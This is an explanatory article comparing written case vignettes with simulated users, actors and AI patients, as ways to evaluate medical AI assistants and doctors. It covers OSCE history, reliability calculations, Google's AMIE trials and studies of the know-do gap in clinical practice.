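# Written Case Descriptions and Simulated Users in the Evaluation of Interactive Assistants

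## What is the difference between a written case and a simulated user?

An interactive assistant is a program that helps people by conversing with them. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue and answer text. People who build or study assistants test them in two main ways. They can give the assistant a written case, which describes a complete situation in one message, and score the reply. Or they can have the assistant talk with a simulated user, a person or program playing a user who knows the situation but reveals it piece by piece, and score the conversation. The two tests can produce different scores even when they start from the same facts.

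The fixed description is usually called a written case or, in medicine, a vignette. *Methods to improve quality performance at scale in lower- and middle-income countries* quotes Alexander and Becker's 1978 definition of vignettes as "short descriptions of a person or a social situation" that mention precisely the factors thought to matter for a judgment. Medicine adopted them because they let every doctor assess an identical patient. In the other test, the user's part is played by a simulated user. Medicine also used these first, in the form of trained actors known as standardized patients. Kurtz (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, uses "simulated patient" for all such patients and "virtual patient" for one inside a computer program. A language model playing the role is called an AI-simulated user or, when the case is medical, an AI patient.

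### The parts of each test

Both tests have the same parts, arranged differently. Each has a case (the facts of the situation), a prompt (the instructions the assistant receives), and someone who supplies the facts. The assistant answers, perhaps with a letter from A to D or in free prose, and a judge (a person or another model) scores the answer against a standard.

In a written case, the writer supplies all the information before the test begins, and the assistant receives the case and the prompt together. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the writer decides what the model learns, in what order and in what register, and that writing a tidy history with exact durations already completes much of the work of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The answer format also matters. The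 health-advice test re-examined in the paper required a single letter as the answer, told the model to rely only on the message in front of it and barred it from asking questions.

With a simulated user, the tester has to write two prompts, because the simulated user is given the case and the assistant is not. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, by Johri, Jeong and colleagues, describes a simple example called CRAFT-MD. The assistant's prompt tells it to ask about symptoms, history, medicines and family until it is confident of a diagnosis. The AI patient's prompt contains the case and tells it to answer in lay language. A third model then grades the assistant's diagnosis by deciding whether it names the same disease as the correct one. Dermatologists checked the patient and the grader on a sample of the conversations, and the grader agreed with them 93% of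 the time.

Many tests with simulated users add a disclosure rule, which specifies what the user volunteers, what it says only when asked, what it withholds and what it gets wrong. Without one, the simulated user tends to be what *VeriSim* (2026) calls the "Idealized Patient", who gives an accurate and complete history as soon as anyone asks.

### One headache, tested twice

Headache is a good example because one easily omitted fact can decide the answer. In a thunderclap headache, the pain goes from nothing to its maximum in seconds or minutes. *Other primary headaches*, a clinical review, says that this speed, rather than the severity, helps with diagnosis. *NÃO É PRIMÁRIA*, a Portuguese mnemonic for headache warning signs, lists subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, as the most prevalent of more than a hundred published causes of thunderclap headache.

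Take an invented patient. The written version might run:

> A 52-year-old woman has had a severe headache for three hours. It began while she was lifting a suitcase and reached its worst within a minute. Her neck is stiff and she has vomited once. She takes apixaban, an anticoagulant, for an irregular heartbeat. She has no fever and has never had migraine. What should she do?

The woman in the written case should call an ambulance. The case includes all the evidence, so an assistant that knows what a sudden onset means and that anticoagulants make bleeding more dangerous can get full marks without asking her any questions.

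A simulated user can work from the same facts with a disclosure rule. She opens with "My head really hurts, what should I do?" She mentions the sudden onset only if the assistant asks how the pain began, and the stiff neck only if it asks about other symptoms. She misremembers her medicine as a blood-pressure tablet.

A good conversation is short. The assistant asks when the pain started and how fast it came on, and she says, "About three hours ago. It just hit me, I was lifting a suitcase." It asks what else she has noticed and learns about her neck. That is enough for the assistant to tell her to call an ambulance. It then asks what medicines she takes, so that the crew will know. "Just my blood-pressure tablet," she says. "They gave me a card for it, in case I bleed." A card like that goes with an anticoagulant, not a blood-pressure tablet, so the assistant should point out the mismatch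 and ask her to take the medicine box with her. If she then asks whether all this could wait until Monday, the assistant has to explain why it can't.

In a bad conversation, which is even shorter, the assistant takes the opening line at face value and suggests paracetamol and a dark room. The same assistant might well have answered the written version correctly.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave members of the British public written medical scenarios and had them ask a language model for help. Two participants with the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one of them said that the headache had come on suddenly. That participant got advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in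 a dark room. A single pair of conversations can't prove that this detail caused the difference, since a language model may answer even identical messages differently. A severe headache with a stiff neck is also alarming even if the user doesn't mention a sudden onset. But a written case that always includes the sudden onset can't show a tester what happens when a user leaves it out.

Both the written case and the simulated user show an assistant's knowledge and reasoning, but only the conversation with the simulated user shows whether it asks questions and knows when to stop. In CRAFT-MD, dermatologists scored these two skills separately. GPT-4, now an old model, gathered a complete relevant history in 71% of the conversations they read, but the dermatologists could identify a single most likely diagnosis from the information it had when it stopped in only 53%. The difference is slightly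 less clear for contradictions. An author can put one in a written case, but the assistant can only point it out; it can't ask the woman to read out the label. Similarly, a judge can grade the clarity of a single answer, but the assistant can correct a misunderstanding only if a user reveals one, for example by replying "so Monday, then?"

A written case can be laid out as dialogue. Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, had a scripted doctor question AI patients about headaches and then gave the finished transcripts to two other models. Some transcripts covered all 40 listed clinical features and some only 8. For decisions about scans and lumbar punctures, the rate at which GPT-5.2 replied that it was inappropriate to decide was 5.2% with all 40 features and 13.8% with only 8. The design can therefore show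 whether a model recognises that information is missing, but the transcripts count as written cases here because the model had no way of getting that information.

### The range between the extremes

Several methods fall between a written case and a real person in trouble. The ratings below are rough, and any of them can change depending on how carefully the method is designed.

| Method | Control over the facts | Cost | Repeatability | Realism |
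|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written case | Complete | Very low | Same text every time | Low |
| Case split over turns | High | Low | High; order and phrasing may vary | Low to moderate |
| Replayed real conversation | Complete up to the point of replay | Low once someone has the recording | Same text every time | Real wording, but replies cannot adapt |
| Scripted user | High | Low to moderate | High | Moderate until the talk leaves the script |
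| AI-simulated user | Moderate to high | Low | Moderate | Moderate, and disputed |
| Human actor | Fairly high, with training | High | Moderate | High |
| Real user | Low | Moderate to high | Low | Highest |

The smallest change to a written case is to split it over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) cuts complete instructions into pieces and releases at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. An assistant that answers before the last piece arrives will say three hours, but the correct answer is five. The method tests whether an assistant waits for missing facts and is willing to revise its answer. It is a much weaker test of whether the assistant asks for those facts,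 because they arrive either way.

Replaying a recorded conversation keeps the words of real people. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) shows why the earlier turns must be included. Even when a compressed reconstruction replaced the full conversation, the model's answer differed in behaviour in 30.8% of cases. Replay becomes a problem after the new assistant's first answer, because the next recorded message replies to something a different assistant did. In an example from *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), a programmer scolds a coding assistant for committing a change too early, which makes no sense if the new assistant has not committed anything.

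A script with conditions ("send this message only if the code is already in") solves part of this problem, but it tends to run out of suitable messages. When Kim and colleagues tested a simulated user of this kind, it usually had no fitting message once the assistant left the recorded path, so it accepted the work or told the assistant to continue. At least one of these passive replies appeared in 96% of its replays. Human interviewers can also work from a script. In *Assessing competence of mid-level providers delivering primary health care in India*, an interviewer states the main complaint and gives a standard reply whenever the health worker asks a relevant question. The study calls this a vignette, so readers can't identify the method from the label alone.

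Much of the appeal of AI-simulated users is that they save time and money. Johri and colleagues estimate that 10,000 conversations with simulated patients take 48 to 72 hours of computing and about 15 hours of expert time, compared with 500 hours of acting and 650 hours of reading if people play the patients and experts read everything. Much of the saving in expert time comes from having experts read only a sample, which a tester could also do with human patients. Recruiting ordinary people can also be inexpensive. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, roughly £2,900 in all, for 2,400 responses, although collecting them took almost eight weeks. Those participants were real users of the assistant, but they weren't ill and were acting on an assigned scenario, so they fall somewhere between the last two rows of the table.

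### Reliability, validity and matched comparison

A test is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives nearly the same result. It is valid if it measures what the tester says it measures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. If the simulated user in the headache case sometimes reveals the sudden onset in her first message, against instructions, the scores will vary from run to run. If she reveals it every time, the scores will be consistent but too high. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity but not sufficient.

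With language models, a score may vary because the simulated user or the judge is inconsistent, which is a fault in the test, or because the assistant gives different advice to the same person on different days, which is a finding about the assistant. Repeating a written case separates these causes fairly well because only the judge can vary besides the assistant. Repeating a conversation doesn't separate them well because the simulated user can also vary.

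Validity also depends on the claim a score is used to support. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing of interest. Only 53% of the 445 LLM benchmarks it reviewed offered evidence of construct validity. A high mark on the written headache case is decent evidence that an assistant knows what a thunderclap headache means, but much weaker evidence that it would have got this woman to hospital. A conversation with a simulated user gives better evidence for the second claim, but only to the extent that the simulated user behaves like people who have headaches.

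To find out how the choice of method affects scores, researchers need to test the same assistants on the same cases under both methods, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Replacing a multiple-choice exam with a free conversation changes at least two things at once. Johri and colleagues ran 2,000 cases in four forms: the written case, a full conversation, a conversation that ends after the patient's opening description, and the full conversation rewritten as a single paragraph. The rewritten paragraph contains only what the patient revealed. If an assistant does worse on it than on the written case, the likely reason is missing facts. An assistant that does better on the paragraph than in the conversation probably has trouble with facts scattered over many turns.

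Written cases and simulated users can give assistants different average scores, different rankings, or both. If every assistant lost 30 points in conversation, the average would fall by 30 points but the ranking would stay the same. Researchers measure agreement between rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods order the assistants identically, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and -1 when one reverses the other. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models the same medical cases, first as complete records and then through an AI patient. GPT-4o fell from 67.5% correct to 31.6%, and HuatuoGPT, a model built for medicine, fell from 60.6% to 35.9%. GPT-4o led by about seven points on the records but trailed by about four in conversation, so a hospital choosing the higher scorer of the two would pick a different model depending on the test. Kimi-K2.5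 came first on both tests.

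## How does medicine examine doctors with actors, and how has AI done in the same kind of examination?

Medical schools traditionally tested bedside skill with the "long case". A student typically spent an hour with a real patient while no examiner watched, then presented the findings and answered whatever the examiners chose to ask, according to MSCAA's guidance for medical examiners, *The Structured Clinical Examination*. One student might get a simple case and a lenient examiner, and the next a rambling patient and a strict examiner, so nobody could tell how much of the difference in their marks was due to luck.

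In 1964, the neurologist Howard Barrows and the educator Stephen Abrahamson, at the University of Southern California, described the "programmed patient", a healthy person who had learned to imitate a neurological illness and could repeat the performance for one student after another. This person then reported what each student had done. Programmed patients were later called standardized patients, a name that emphasizes the consistency of the performance.

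Ronald Harden and colleagues in Dundee reorganised the rest of the examination. *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (2013) dates the first description of their method to 1975. Students moved round a hospital ward, spending five minutes at each of about 16 stations. They performed a task at one station, such as testing a patient's reflexes, then answered questions about their findings at the next, and could not go back to do anything they had missed. Harden's group still used real patients for much of the examination, but for history-taking they preferred someone playing a part, because a real patient gets tired of telling the same story and tells it differently each time.

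In 1990 the American educator George Miller arranged tests of this kind in a pyramid with four levels: knows, knows how, shows how and does. In the sudden headache case from the first section, a student who *knows* can say that a bleed around the brain causes such headaches. One who *knows how* can read the written case and work out that the woman needs an ambulance. One who *shows how* gets the story out of an actor and then sends her to hospital. The top level, *does*, is what the same person does in ordinary practice, with no examiner present. A written case tests the second level and an OSCE the third. Unannounced standardized patients come closest to testing the fourth. *Quality of care* (Akachi and Kruk, 2016) describes them as trained actors who visit a clinic without warning and fill in a checklist afterwards. Miller argued that success at one level is weak evidence about the level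 above. The next section covers how well doctors' results on written cases match their results with actors.

### Inside one station

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) prints the whole file for one station of its video-call OSCE. The case writer started from the diagnosis. Maria Lopez, an invented 38-year-old office administrator, has gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, probably from taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. The file also lists other reasonable diagnoses, suitable tests and the right treatment. A Canadian organisation that specialises in OSCEs wrote the cases, and American doctors checked them. This check matters because an error in the file leads to an error in every candidate's mark. A Dutch study of out-of-hours telephone lines, *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, also had a panel of general practitioners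 check its cases and agree on how urgent each one was.

Lopez always opens with the same complaint, a dull ache in her upper stomach for about a week, with nausea and some burping, worse after meals. The script lists everything else under a heading for facts the actor should give only if asked. These include the ibuprofen, her two or three cups of coffee a day, and that she has had no black stools, a possible sign of bleeding. This is a relatively simple disclosure rule, because Lopez never forgets a fact or gets one wrong.

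The actor also learns how to behave. Lopez should sound calm and a little tired, hold her upper abdomen now and then, and point just below the breastbone if the doctor asks where it hurts. *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient* describes how one group prepared its actors. Candidates went through an interview and two workshops, and the five selected learned the patient's history, family background, personality and mood from a detailed script. They then practised posture, facial expression and emotional reactions so that the patient would be believable and the same for everyone.

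A conventional station lasts five to ten minutes, according to *Techniques for measuring clinical competence* (Newble, 2004). One or two examiners watch and score, although in some versions the actor does the scoring. The Lopez station carries 20 points: six for history-taking, four for observation and examination, four for reasoning, four for treatment and two for communication. A judge can give full, half or no credit for each item. Items in different categories can depend on one another. A doctor who never asks about medicines loses a point for history-taking and can also lose marks for reasoning, treatment and communication, because it will then be hard to name the likely cause, stop the ibuprofen or explain the problem to the patient.

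Checklists replaced the examiner's overall impression because they made examiners agree more often. They have a weakness that Newble calls trivialization, in which marks go to whatever is easy to define and not to something equally important but harder to define. Students who see the checklists then learn to perform the listed items. Global ratings, in which a trained examiner judges the performance as a whole, are about as reliable as checklists and sometimes more so. Newble prefers a mixture, with checklists for specific things the candidate must do and global ratings for matters such as the general approach to the patient.

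A global rating can also set the pass mark. Examiners rate each performance as pass, borderline or fail, separately from the checklist, and the average checklist score of the borderline group becomes the pass mark for that station. The AI trials described below have no pass mark. They compare a system with a group of doctors, so they show which scored higher but not whether either was good enough.

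### How accurate are the actors?

An actor can play the case badly or misreport what the doctor did. Newble, summarizing earlier research, says that well-trained standardized patients can't be told apart from real ones and that their performances stay stable over time. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, treats standardized patients as a gold standard for measuring what clinicians do, but says that they need careful and detailed training in the particular case.

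The actors' reports of what the doctor did are easier to check, because they can be compared with a recording. Luck and Peabody (2002), in *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, sent actors unannounced into four Californian clinics with hidden recorders. They had trained 45 professional actors, over five sessions each, to play one of eight cases and remember what the doctor did. Right after each visit, the actor marked 35 to 45 checklist items as done or not done. A medical records specialist then scored a transcript of the visit against the same checklist.

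Across 40 usable recordings and 1,258 items, the actors' checklists matched the transcripts 91% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81. The actors ticked 95% of the items the doctor had done, but correctly left blank only 85% of those the doctor hadn't. About two thirds of the disagreements favoured the doctor, which raised scores by roughly three percentage points. Luck and Peabody attribute this to having told the actors, "when in doubt, give the provider the benefit of the doubt."

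That is a good result for the method, but the study has some gaps. Because the visits were recorded only in sound, 287 items of physical examination went unchecked. Each actor made only one recording, so the study can't show whether an actor is consistent from one visit to the next. Doctors said they had spotted the actor in 27 of the 40 visits. They had all agreed in advance to receive such visits, which probably made them more alert; the studies in the systematic review that reported detection found low rates. Detection matters little for a test of the actor's memory, but more for any claim that the visit shows how doctors behave when unobserved.

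### Why one station says little about a doctor

When Harden's group designed the OSCE, inconsistent examiners looked like the main threat to fair marks. Later research found that case specificity was a much bigger threat. Newble reports that a doctor's performance on one problem is a very poor predictor of their performance on another, even a similar one. A doctor who handles Maria Lopez well may struggle with a dizzy pensioner. Testing the doctor with a second patient might reveal this, but adding a second examiner at the Lopez station would not.

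The Spearman-Brown formula shows how many patients an examination needs. If one station has reliability r, then n comparable stations together have reliability

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Reliability here is the correlation to expect between the same candidates' scores on two examinations of the same length with different cases. Newble gives a reliability of about 0.6 for a 90-minute OSCE for final-year students, which he calls unacceptable. Suppose those 90 minutes held nine ten-minute stations. Putting R = 0.6 and n = 9 into the formula gives 0.6 + 4.8r = 9r, so r, the reliability of a single station, is 0.6/4.2, or about 0.14.

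With r at one seventh, the formula simplifies to R = n/(n + 6). At a single station, one part of the variation between candidates' scores comes from general skill for every six parts that come from things specific to that station, such as a familiar disease, a lucky question or a generous examiner. Averaging over n stations leaves the part from general skill unchanged and divides the other six by n.

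| Ten-minute stations | Testing time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 0.14 |
| 4 | 40 minutes | 0.40 |
| 9 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 0.60 |
| 14 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 0.70 |
| 24 | 4 hours | 0.80 |
| 54 | 9 hours | 0.90 |

Adding stations raises reliability a lot at first and very little later. Reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common target for examinations that decide careers, takes four hours of testing. Newble says an OSCE used alone needs four to eight. The calculation assumes that extra stations are as good as the first nine and that nobody gets tired, so if anything it underestimates the time needed.

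Few schools can afford this. Newble's own school added a 90-minute written paper to its 90-minute OSCE and got a combined reliability of 0.8, but the written paper alone had the same reliability. The OSCE didn't make the marks more consistent, but it was worth including because it tested something the written paper couldn't.

### The end of the American test

From 2004, the main United States medical licensing examination included a part called Step 2 Clinical Skills, which required candidates to spend a day with twelve standardized patients at one of five test centres. The bodies that run the examination suspended this part in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They first planned to bring it back in a better form, but gave up the plan in January 2021, citing their progress with the redesign and rapid changes in medical education, practice and technology. They did not claim that actors measure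 clinical skill badly.

Critics had attacked the test for years, mostly over its cost. The fee was about $1,300, and about 95% of American students passed on their first attempt, so students collectively paid around $26,000 in fees for each failure the test identified, not counting flights and hotels. Most of those who failed passed the next time. In 2013, Lehman and Guercio estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that finding one American student who failed twice cost over a million dollars. Students also complained that receiving only a pass or fail result taught them nothing.

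Defenders answered that the examination was the only time someone outside a student's own school watched that student with a patient, and that schools are reluctant to fail people they have taught for years. They could also point to Canada, where Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors and reported in 2007 that those with low communication scores in a similar national examination later drew more complaints to regulators. Canada also dropped its examination in 2021. The two sides were partly arguing about different purposes. The cost per failing student is a fair objection to a test meant only to catch such students. But if schools taught students to interview patients because the test existed, a high pass rate would be a sign of success, and nobody could tell from it how many students would have failed without the test.

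### AMIE by text chat

AI developers began hiring actors around the time licensing bodies were giving them up. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a medical conversation system from Google, in an OSCE of 159 cases. An actor played each case twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order. Afterwards, AMIE and the doctor each listed the possible diagnoses, most likely first. Three specialist doctors rated each consultation, and so did the actor.

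AMIE put the right diagnosis at the top of its list more often than the doctors did. The specialists rated it higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including scales for empathy.

A better diagnosis can come from asking better questions or from interpreting the answers better. Tu and colleagues tried to separate the two by having AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. If AMIE's advantage lay in its questions, it should have done worse with the doctors' transcripts than with its own. It did about equally well with both, and better than the doctors had done from the same conversations. Tu and colleagues conclude that AMIE was about as good as the doctors at gathering information and better at interpreting it.

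The design is clever, but the evidence from it is weaker than the main result. A language model graded these diagnoses, and by its grades AMIE's usual lead over the doctors was statistically significant only when at least the top four diagnoses on each list counted. Failing to find a difference between the two sets of transcripts also doesn't show that they are equally good. No doctor diagnosed from AMIE's conversations, which would have shown whether AMIE's questions were useful to a human.

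The results on information gathering call for further caution because the actors shared information readily, so a mediocre interviewer may have learned the same facts as an excellent one. Tu and colleagues cut the conversations short at various points and found that AMIE could usually make an accurate list of possible diagnoses from the first ten turns, whoever had asked the questions. The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that the actors may have described their symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than a doctor can usually expect.

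Text chat was also an odd way to examine doctors, who rarely consult by typing. In a small pilot by Nagda and colleagues, AMIE and a group of doctors each went through 20 cases by text, voice and video, and a language model marked the results. The doctors scored 56% by text, 67% by voice and 69% by video. AMIE scored 72%, 74% and 80%, so its lead was smaller by video than by text. For history-taking alone, the doctors scored 58% when typing and 78% when speaking, which nearly eliminated AMIE's advantage. The margins of error are wide with only 20 cases, but the direction of the results is unsurprising.

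The next large trial, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), still used text. It compared AMIE with 21 doctors on 100 invented patients, each followed over several visits. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*, AMIE performed comparably to the doctors, and in some cases better, at choosing accurate treatments, ordering tests and following guidelines.

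### AMIE by video

The main trial in Nagda and colleagues, published in August 2026, moved the examination to video calls. Its version of AMIE, which runs on Google's Gemini models, has three components: one talks to the patient, another tracks what still needs asking, and the third monitors the video and sound for signs such as a cough or a wince. Fifteen professional actors played 100 new cases three times each, with AMIE by video, with AMIE by text chat and with a doctor by video. Ten American primary care doctors split the doctor consultations and kept their cameras off because AMIE has no face.

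Twenty other doctors acted as judges. The same judge marked all three versions of a case, in random order and without being told which was which, though the judge must often have recognised AMIE by its synthetic voice. The judges used the 20-point checklist for each case as well as general rating scales.

| Share of marks or cases | AMIE by video | AMIE by text | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|---|
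| History-taking | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Observation and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Treatment plan | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Whole checklist | 83% | 75% | 68% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 91% | 90% | 77% |

AMIE by video beat the doctors in every row of the table, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Consultations averaged about nine minutes in both groups. On the top three diagnoses, the gap narrowed to 98% for AMIE against 90% for the doctors, which could be due to chance.

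The widest gap is in observation and examination. Under the Lopez station's weights, this category accounts for more than five of the 15 points by which AMIE led on the whole checklist. AMIE repeatedly asked patients to press on their abdomen or move a sore joint on camera, while the doctors mostly relied on talking, perhaps because they normally examine people in person. It is less clear that this made AMIE the better doctor, because the extra thoroughness may have changed few diagnoses. When AMIE worked by text, it could see nothing and scored only 41% for examination, but it listed the right diagnosis first almost as often as it did by video. Nagda and colleagues say further research has to show whether such manoeuvres are worth the patient's time and effort.

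AMIE impressed the actors less than it did the judges. The actors rated it higher than the doctors for assessing their condition (91% against 81%) and for explaining it (88% against 79%). They rated the doctors higher for building a partnership (74% against 66%) and showing interest in the patient as a person (77% against 67%), and rated the two level on rapport. None of the differences on these last three measures was statistically significant, so the statement in the paper's abstract that actors preferred doctors for rapport and partnership is too strong. Switching off the doctors' cameras probably hurt their ratings here. In interviews, some actors said they found AMIE's silences awkward and wondered whether the call had dropped.

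Nobody swapped transcripts in this study, but the checklist has separate marks for history-taking and reasoning. AMIE led by 8 points in history-taking and 14 in reasoning, which fits the earlier finding. This is weak support, because a doctor who has missed a fact will also lose marks for reasoning. AMIE also got extra computing time after each call to write several drafts of its diagnoses and combine them, so its 91% reflects a good deal of later processing as well as the conversation.

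The choice of doctors is another weakness. Ten people, on average four and a half years out of training, represented the whole profession. Each handled about ten cases, which by the calculation above gives a reliability of only about 0.6 for any one doctor. Pooling their results helps, but the paper's margins of error come from resampling the cases and do not account for the choice of doctors. A different ten might have scored several points higher or lower. Google also built AMIE, paid for the study and tuned the system beforehand on simulated consultations with similar checklists, although an outside organisation wrote the cases.

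Nagda and colleagues state that AMIE isn't ready for use with patients. In one consultation, the patient moved the wrong knee and AMIE missed the mistake. In separate automated tests on short clips, it scored 24% on tremor and 3% on nystagmus, a flickering of the eyes that can be a sign of a problem in the brain or inner ear.

Other limits come from using actors. The trial left out skin disease because actors can't produce a rash, and it also excluded children, pregnancy and hospital patients. Few of the actors were old, though many of the illnesses they played are most common in old age. The patients they played were also very cooperative. In the file for Maria Lopez, for example, the actor is told that if the doctor asks about her medicines, she should look slightly concerned, name the ibuprofen, say how long she has been taking it and why, and ask, "Could that be making it worse?"

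## When the same doctors were tested with written cases and with actors, did the results agree?

In American studies, average scores on the two tests were within about five percentage points of each other. In India and China, health workers often did far worse with an actor they believed was an ordinary patient than in an interview about the same illness, and Dutch doctors did less in their own practices than in an examination. People who argue for written cases as a cheap substitute for actors usually cite the American studies.

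### The American studies

*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) reports a 1997 trial at two Veterans Affairs medical centres. The researchers picked 20 doctors at random from 98 volunteers and tested each on eight cases in three ways. Unannounced actors came to the clinic and reported what the doctor did, the researchers read the medical records of those visits, and the doctors worked through written vignettes that matched the actors' cases exactly. Each score was the percentage of criteria met on a list used for all three methods. The doctors averaged 76.2% with the actors, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% on the medical records.

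*Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (Peabody, Luck and colleagues, 2004) repeated the comparison with 116 doctors at four sites, two of them private. The doctors scored 73% with actors, 68% on vignettes and 63% in their records, with margins of error of about a point. *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation* (2004) looked only at preventive care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, in 480 actor visits and 480 vignettes completed by 71 doctors. The doctors covered 57% of the preventive items with actors and 54% on vignettes, and their records showed 46%. Scores ranged from 40% to 67% across clinics, and the vignettes predicted that variation about as well as the actors did.

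The records probably scored lowest because doctors don't write down everything they do. It is more surprising that doctors scored slightly lower on vignettes than with actors in a busy clinic. The actors may have marked generously, which would explain part of the difference. Generous marking raised scores by about three points in Luck and Peabody's recorded visits. If it did the same in the 2004 study, the true gap was closer to two points than five.

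The agreement is good, but these vignettes revealed the case in stages, whereas a written case in the strict sense gives everything in one message. UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) explains that the doctor would "see the patient" on a computer and follow the normal sequence of a visit. History-taking was one of the five things scored, so the doctor had to decide what to ask before learning the answers. This kind of test is closer to a scripted user than to the paragraph about the woman with the suitcase, so its agreement with actors is weak evidence that a complete description would agree with them too.

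The actors' visits may also have felt like a test to the doctors. According to UCSF, the researchers had warned them that actors might visit during the coming year. If the doctors spotted the actors anywhere near as often as those in Luck and Peabody's recorded visits did, many of them were more careful than usual with both the written cases and the actors.

### The gap between knowledge and practice

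The know-do gap is the difference between what health workers say they would do and what they actually do. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review of work in poorer countries, calls it an "empirical regularity in most studies".

*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) tested 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, India, four fifths of whom had no formal medical degree. In the written case, an interviewer described a father whose two-year-old had had loose stools for two days, then read out scripted answers to the practitioner's questions. In the other test, an actor playing such a father came to the practice unannounced. The researchers randomly assigned each practitioner the father of a child with diarrhoea (178 practitioners) or pneumonia (162).

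The child with diarrhoea needed oral rehydration salts, a cheap powder dissolved in water to prevent dehydration, and no other drugs. In the vignette interview, 72.4% of practitioners said they would give the salts, but only 17.4% gave them to the actor. Potentially harmful treatment rose from 20.9% in the interview to 71.9% with the actor, which is the better-known result.

That second comparison is easy to misread because it counts only practitioners who chose harmful drugs without the salts. Another 68.8% of practitioners in the interview named the salts together with drugs the child didn't need, usually antibiotics. With them included, the share choosing at least one unnecessary or harmful drug was 90% in the interview and 89% with the actor. Practitioners chose such drugs about as often whether or not they knew it was a test, but they left out the salts more often with the actor.

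Two studies in rural China found gaps of a similar size. Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, sent actors who reported a fever and a cough that had lasted two to three weeks. They counted a doctor as correct for ordering a chest X-ray or sputum test, or referring the patient elsewhere. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, tested doctors on diabetes and angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart).

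| Case and measure | Vignette | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| Bihar, diarrhoea: gave rehydration salts | 72% | 17% |
| Bihar, diarrhoea: gave an unnecessary or harmful drug | 90% | 89% |
| Bihar, pneumonia: gave the correct drugs | 9% | 13% |
| China, tuberculosis: tested or referred the patient | 81% | 36% |
| China, diabetes: diagnosed diabetes | 95% | 80% |
| China, diabetes: specified type 2 | 30% | 4% |
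| China, diabetes: correct treatment overall | 34% | 34% |
| China, diabetes: harmful drug, among those giving any medicine | 3% | 38% |
| China, angina: correct diagnosis | 17% | 20% |

The size of the gap depends on the illness and on what the researchers count. For pneumonia and angina, the practitioners knew so little that their scores could hardly fall when they saw actors. The result for type 2 diabetes may be partly an artefact, since a doctor who tells a patient "you have diabetes" may see no reason to add which type. The tuberculosis result is harder to dismiss as an artefact, because the definition of a correct answer was lenient and the same doctors who passed in the interview often sent the actor home with antibiotics.

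In the American studies, doctors did slightly better with standardized patients than on vignettes. Sylvia and colleagues overlook these studies when they write that every comparison of the two methods has found a know-do gap, with doctors doing better on the vignettes.

In both Chinese studies, a member of the research team acted out the vignette, so the doctor had to ask for the facts in either test. The gap in results therefore can't come from giving doctors the complete case in only one of the tests. The main difference was whether the doctor thought the patient was real. In terms of Miller's pyramid, these studies measure the gap between what clinicians can do on request and what they do in ordinary practice.

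### The same actors in an examination and in practice

Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991), in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, used actors for both tests instead of vignettes. They first sent actors with four cases (headache, diarrhoea, shoulder pain and a diabetes check-up) to Dutch general practitioners during normal surgery hours. Five months later, 34 of these doctors came to the medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different actors. The doctors were told to do their best and had no time limit. None of the 34 had detected an actor during the earlier visits.

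Across the four cases, the doctors performed an average of 81.8 actions in the examination and 54.7 in their own surgeries, a difference of 49%. Of the 27 extra actions, national standards classed only 12 as obligatory, four as optional and 11 as superfluous. The four consultations took a total of 56 minutes in the examination and 39 in the surgeries. In an earlier study, *Simulated patients in general practice*, Rethans and van Boven (1987) sent actors posing as patients with a urinary infection to 48 doctors, then gave the doctors the same case in writing two months later. The overall scores were about equal, but the doctors also proposed more unnecessary actions in the written test.

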